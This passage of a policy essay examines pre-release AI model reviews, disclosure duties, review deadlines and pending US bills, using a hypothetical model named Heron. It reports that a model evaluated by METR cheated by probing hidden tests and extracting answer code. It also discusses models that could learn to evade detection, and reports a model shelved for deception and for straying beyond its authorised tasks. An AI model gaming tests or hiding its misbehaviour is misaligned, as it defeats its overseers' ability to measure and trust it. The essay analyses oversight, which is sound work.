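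Another reply is strict liability, under which a company pays for all the harm its product causes, even if it took care. Customers would then be compensated for any harm, and in the model it would no longer matter whether disclosure was compulsory. That works less well for AI, where the victims may not be customers and the damage may be more than the company can pay. Shavell (1994) had supported compulsory disclosure by sellers more firmly in an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, arguing that voluntary disclosure leads to too much spending on information.

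This objection is theoretical, and nobody appears to have measured whether AI developers test less when they have to publish the results. Developers also have reasons to test that ordinary manufacturers may lack, since a dangerous model runs on their own computers first. And companies drop tests for other reasons, as OpenAI did with its persuasion tests before California's disclosure law took effect. The objection is serious enough to justify requiring developers to test as well as disclose, but it is not a good reason to keep results secret.

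### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Early evidence may not settle whether to release a model. METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 26 June, the day OpenAI began the limited preview. OpenAI had given METR access to the final model, to a version without its safeguards, and to the model's unedited written reasoning.

METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators first estimate how long an expert takes on each task, then fit a curve to the model's results.

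METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
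|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Suppose OpenAI had planned to delay any model with a horizon above 40 hours. The first estimate would have supported release, while the second and third would have supported delay. But the second estimate's interval starts at 13 hours, so it would hardly have settled whether to delay.

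METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. It did not think Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed Sol below High, the level under Critical.

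Four more weeks of the same tests would probably not have helped, because more runs cannot settle how to count cheating. Spending that time building tasks that are harder to cheat on might have been worthwhile. With the numbers in the first example, a test has to catch at least 26% of serious flaws to justify a four-week wait.

Readers also have to consider that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead it to change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

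METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR might be more worried by a later model that seemed to behave much better, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that checking for this requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

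## Rules that bring evidence forward or reopen a decision

Suppose a law gives government reviewers 30 days to test Heron before the company releases it to forty security firms, which expect access at noon on 27 April. The reviewers get the model on 28 March, so their time runs out on the evening of 26 April, while one long hacking exercise is still running. The exercise ends the next morning, on day 31, and shows that Heron can take over a widely used hospital records system without human help.

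No American or EU law requires such a review today. Members of Congress, a think tank and two AI companies have proposed rules that would bring evidence forward or let officials act on it later. What happened to Heron that morning would depend heavily on which rule was in force.

### A serious result on day 31

The rule has to specify when the 30 days begin. If they begin when the company hands over any version of the model, the company could send an early snapshot on 28 March and the final version on 18 April, leaving reviewers nine days to test the version customers will get. It is safer to start the count once reviewers have the release version and the documents on a fixed list, and to pause it while they wait for anything missing. Without a fixed list, officials could delay a launch indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more documents.

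Executive Order 14409 sets a maximum length for the review, which protects the company from an endless one, but no minimum to protect the reviewers from being rushed. Even a longer review, such as one of 60 days, eventually runs out of time. What happens to Heron depends mostly on whether its release goes ahead or waits at that point, and on whether the reviewers can block it.

| Rule | What happens to Heron on 27 April |
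|---|---|
| Reviewers can only advise, and release goes ahead at the deadline | The firms get Heron at noon unless the company decides to hold it |
| Reviewers can block, but only before the deadline | The firms get Heron at noon, because the power to block ended the night before |
| Reviewers can block and may extend the review once by 30 days | Heron waits until 26 May at the latest, if the reviewers asked for the extension in time |
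| Release waits until the reviewers finish, and they can block | Heron stays where it is until the company fixes the problem |
| No review before release, but officials can suspend a model | The firms get Heron at noon and may lose it again within days |

The rule should also cover what the reviewers publish. If they can only advise, publication is the main pressure on the company, because its customers would see that it had launched against advice. In this case, the reviewers could announce on 27 April that they had found a serious hacking risk, and publish the details once the maker of the records system had fixed the flaw.

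Suppose instead that the reviewers finished on day 25 and cleared Heron, and a university laboratory found the weakness on day 31. A rule delaying release until the reviewers finished would not help, because they had already finished. They would need the power to reopen their decision.

### If the reviewers are late

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal called "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI". Khan (2026) reprints it and examines each provision in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under the proposal, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law for any reason, including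 a lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's proposal would let Heron's maker launch on day 31. A reasonable argument for this is that a company cannot control how many people an agency hires, and officials who disliked a company could hurt it by doing nothing if release had to wait for them. But Khan objects that the rule is weakest when the agency is busiest. A developer that expected a bad result would also have a reason to answer questions slowly.

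Suppose CAISI has two teams, and each needs the full 30 days to test a model. If three companies submit models on the same day, one model goes untested, and its maker can release it on day 31. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. With a 30-day extension, a team could start testing the third model on day 31 and finish on day 60. The two teams could test four models this way, but a fifth would still go untested.

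The American AI Security Act, a House bill from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would make National Security Agency reviews of AI models compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and would take place before a model's first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

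Under this bill, if Heron's reviewers noticed by 26 April that the exercise was unfinished and extended the review, they could use the result. Otherwise, the company could launch Heron even after receiving the result. A reviewer with any doubt would therefore extend the review, and 60 days might become the normal length.

A Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal comes closer to requiring developers to delay release. It would send the most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The version introduced in the U.S. Senate would bar developers from deploying such a model until they have met their duties under the bill, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Because release depends on compliance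 rather than a date, a company still in testing on day 31 would probably have to wait.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the Washington think tank Third Way, proposes a mandatory review that would determine whether a model is safe to release and keep it off the market if it fails. Decisions to block or release would have time limits and be reversible as far as possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. The memo leaves open whether CAISI or licensed private firms should conduct the review. It also does not specify how many days the review may take or what happens if it is late, so it does not resolve the Heron case. Khan notes that Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block a model that failed its tests or reverse its release.

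### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers and emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, has no review period. As in California, a developer could deploy a model as soon as it had published a report. The Act relies instead on private firms that continuously monitor the largest developers, and on a power to suspend a model.

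These firms, called independent verification organisations, would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would use unredacted records to judge whether the developer's safeguards and practices were adequate, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back unfavourable findings. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

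Under the Act, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had happened. An earlier draft, summarised by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, allowed developers 15 days. A verifier would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of deciding that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

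Heron's hospital result comes from a test and has harmed nobody, so it probably would not count as an incident or start the developer's deadline. Notice to the Secretary would then depend on the verifier. If the verifier learned of the result on 27 April and judged the risk imminent that day, the Secretary would hear by 30 April, three days after the firms began using Heron.

If the verifier thought the risk serious but not imminent, and the result undermined its last report, the process would be slower:

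| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Verifier sends a supplemental report to officials and the company | 4 May |
| Company tells the verifier how it will respond | 11 May, the day of general release |
| Verifier gives its opinion of that response | 18 May |
| Officials receive the company's response and the verifier's opinion | 25 May |

Officials would know about the problem a week before general release, but they might not learn whether the proposed fix was adequate until two weeks after release.

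The Secretary could act sooner by issuing an emergency order restricting a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would require only a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent, and would lapse within 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days, with a new finding required for each renewal. The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June.

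The Act would also change when the public learned about Heron. A company that deployed a model under confidentiality agreements for security reasons could delay its public report until it released the model without those agreements, as long as officials already had the report. If the forty firms had signed such agreements, Heron's maker could publish on 11 May and still be on time.

King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the Act the most promising bill so far because licensed verifiers can update their methods, while technical standards written into law go out of date. Sexton's main criticism is that the Act never requires anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it. He is right, and on day 31 that decision matters most.

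### Where the proposals stand

None of the bills is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require more incident reporting.

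| Proposal | Can officials stop a release? | If the review is late | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | No | The company may release | Company proposal |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, if the company does not follow recommendations | The company may release | House bill, introduced 10 November |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes, if the developer has not complied | Release probably waits | Senate bill |
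| Third Way's plan | Yes | Not specified | Think-tank memo |
| FRONTIER Act | Only by emergency order | No review before release | House bill, under revision |

Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The new Democratic majorities will probably be more receptive, but President Trump would still have to sign a bill or Congress would have to override his veto. He has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees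 interest in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Capacity, political misuse and smaller developers

A review is of little use if reviewers don't have time to do it. Sexton thinks systematic testing would take at least $100 million a year, several times CAISI's current budget. Khan doubts that even this would let CAISI meet firm deadlines, because it would have to compete with AI companies for a small number of experts and build classified computing facilities.

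Private verifiers would do some of the work, but somebody has to license and supervise them. The bill's text supports the claim in the title of *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill establishes the Under Secretary's post in a single definition, gives the holder 180 days to write several sets of rules, and provides no money beyond registration fees. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 August. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so their deadline could fall in the second half of 2028.

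The best reply to the capacity objection is to phase in the duties. Congress could start with the few most capable models and keep state laws in force until the federal system works. Khan warns that OpenAI's plan could cancel state rules before their replacement exists. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, poses a similar risk.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. An official who can block a dangerous model can also block one because the president dislikes the company that made it, and Sexton points to the Fable suspension as a warning. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. Requiring reasons, hearings and expiry dates for orders would help. But except on constitutional grounds, a company could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order followed, and a 45-day wait could last most of a model's useful life.

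The Act would also make emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not have stopped the Fable order, because an administration could say it was acting on other grounds, such as export control.

Letting private verifiers make the judgement would put some distance between politicians and the decision. But developers would pay the verifiers, and Sexton fears that they could end up approving models without proper scrutiny. To discourage this, the Act would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the failure and recommended an adequate fix. The threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent, because the Act also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits.

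Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that start-ups reach when they begin to compete with the leaders. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply, in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that it spares smaller firms because its duties apply only to developers that spend heavily on AI research. The annual audit, for example, would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and a company that spends that much can afford an auditor.

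The opposite problem, that the Act could miss dangerous models, may be more serious. The Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, officials could not cover them without a new law. Third Way's plan would consider capability as well as the amount of computing used in training, which makes more sense for a rule about danger.

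### Auditors without a reporting date

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The National Law Review notes that the accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It does not define who counts as independent, set reporting requirements or call for publication.

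The accord therefore sets no deadline for an auditor to report, and the 31 December deadline that the companies later accepted applies only to hiring the auditor. An auditor who found Heron's weakness on day 31 could tell the board committee that day or in a report the following winter, and the company would have met its commitment either way.

The Cato Institute sees advantages in this flexibility, because companies can choose an auditor without waiting for a government licence and change their methods as models change. It says the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke such a public promise. However, a promise is hard to break if it sets no date. Cato also notes that the accord would not bind a new developer that never signed it, and does not limit what the government may do.

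California passed a law on AI auditors in September 2026, but it is not clear that the law sets a date by which auditors must report. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers related to catastrophic risk.

An annual audit would also come too late to affect most releases. If Heron's auditor reported every 31 December, its report on the March tests would arrive about eight months after the firms got the model. To affect a release, the auditor has to report before the company decides and pass on urgent findings within days.

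### What to do with evidence that arrives late

The simplest rule for late evidence is a duty to tell the regulator about any result that undermines the case for release. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already have to revise their Model Reports when such a result appears. The FRONTIER Act gives the equivalent duty to the verifier and allows seven days. It forbids developers too small to need a verifier from knowingly misleading in their public reports, but it does not clearly require them to correct a report that was honest when they wrote it. If Heron's maker were one of these developers, it could learn on day 31 that its report was wrong and leave it uncorrected until the next major change to the model.

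A regulator that can approve or refuse a model can also approve it with conditions. On 26 April it might let the forty firms use Heron if the company finished the hacking exercise by 4 May, with general release on hold until then. Drug companies have often finished such promised studies years late, so missing the deadline needs a consequence that takes effect automatically, without officials having to make a new case. If Heron's maker missed the date, the firms would lose access to the hacking features, which is possible only while the company hosts the model.

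Approvals can also expire. Suppose Heron's approval lasted 90 days and the company had to submit up-to-date evidence for each renewal. A result from day 31 would reach the regulator by the next renewal, even if nobody had reported it earlier. Expiry also puts the burden on the company, which loses its permission if it does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, suspensions expire unless the government renews them. This protects companies from a forgotten or vindictive order, but if the danger remains on day 90, the suspension still lapses unless an official remembers to renew it.

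Frequent renewals would take a lot of testing time. If five developers each had four models on sale, 90-day approvals would mean about 80 renewals a year, far more than CAISI has been able to test. Most renewals would have to be short statements that nothing important had changed, with a random sample selected for full testing.

It may be more efficient to reopen a decision only when something happens. A rule could name the events in advance:

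- the company retrains the model, gives it new tools or publishes its weights;
- someone finds a jailbreak that works across many dangerous subjects;
- the model takes part in a serious incident;
- a new test contradicts a result that the approval relied on.

The FRONTIER Act leaves more to the discretion of the Under Secretary, who could order a fresh assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the company had made the recommended changes, or look into a significant change in risk. This power would cover events nobody had thought to list, but would also make it easier to single out one company. A sensible compromise would make review automatic for the listed events and require written reasons for any other review.

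Finally, someone has to record what the decision-makers had seen. For Heron, the record for 20 April would list each result the leaders received, its date and the version tested, along with the tests still running and any objections. When the hospital result arrived a week later, an investigator could tell from it that the leaders had known the exercise was unfinished and had gone ahead. Without the record, the leaders could say that nobody had told them. A timestamped hash of the record would show whether anyone had changed it later. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers and their verifiers keep full assessment reports and supporting material for five years. That would preserve the evidence but wouldn't necessarily show who had read it before a launch.

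### What companies have done and what they have promised

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

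No law required OpenAI to do this. The episode shows that test results can stop a flagship model shortly before launch, even at a company under heavy pressure to release. It does not show how bad a result has to be, or that OpenAI would do the same if a rival were about to launch something better. The evidence also arrived before launch, and withdrawing a model that customers already depend on would be harder.

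In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful. It is too early to tell how well it will keep this promise.

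In September Amodei had called on all leading developers to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. New Jersey 101.5 reported that Anthropic planned to provide desks, badges and laptops, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to something similar. Evaluators with this access could see a day-31 result the same day, but their contracts would determine whether they could share it outside the company.

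The 14-day wait applies to internal use. If Heron's maker had followed it, its researchers would have started using Heron to improve its successors on 16 March instead of 2 March, still two weeks before the company understood its biology result. The wait would be more effective if it lasted until the company understood a named set of results, however long that took.
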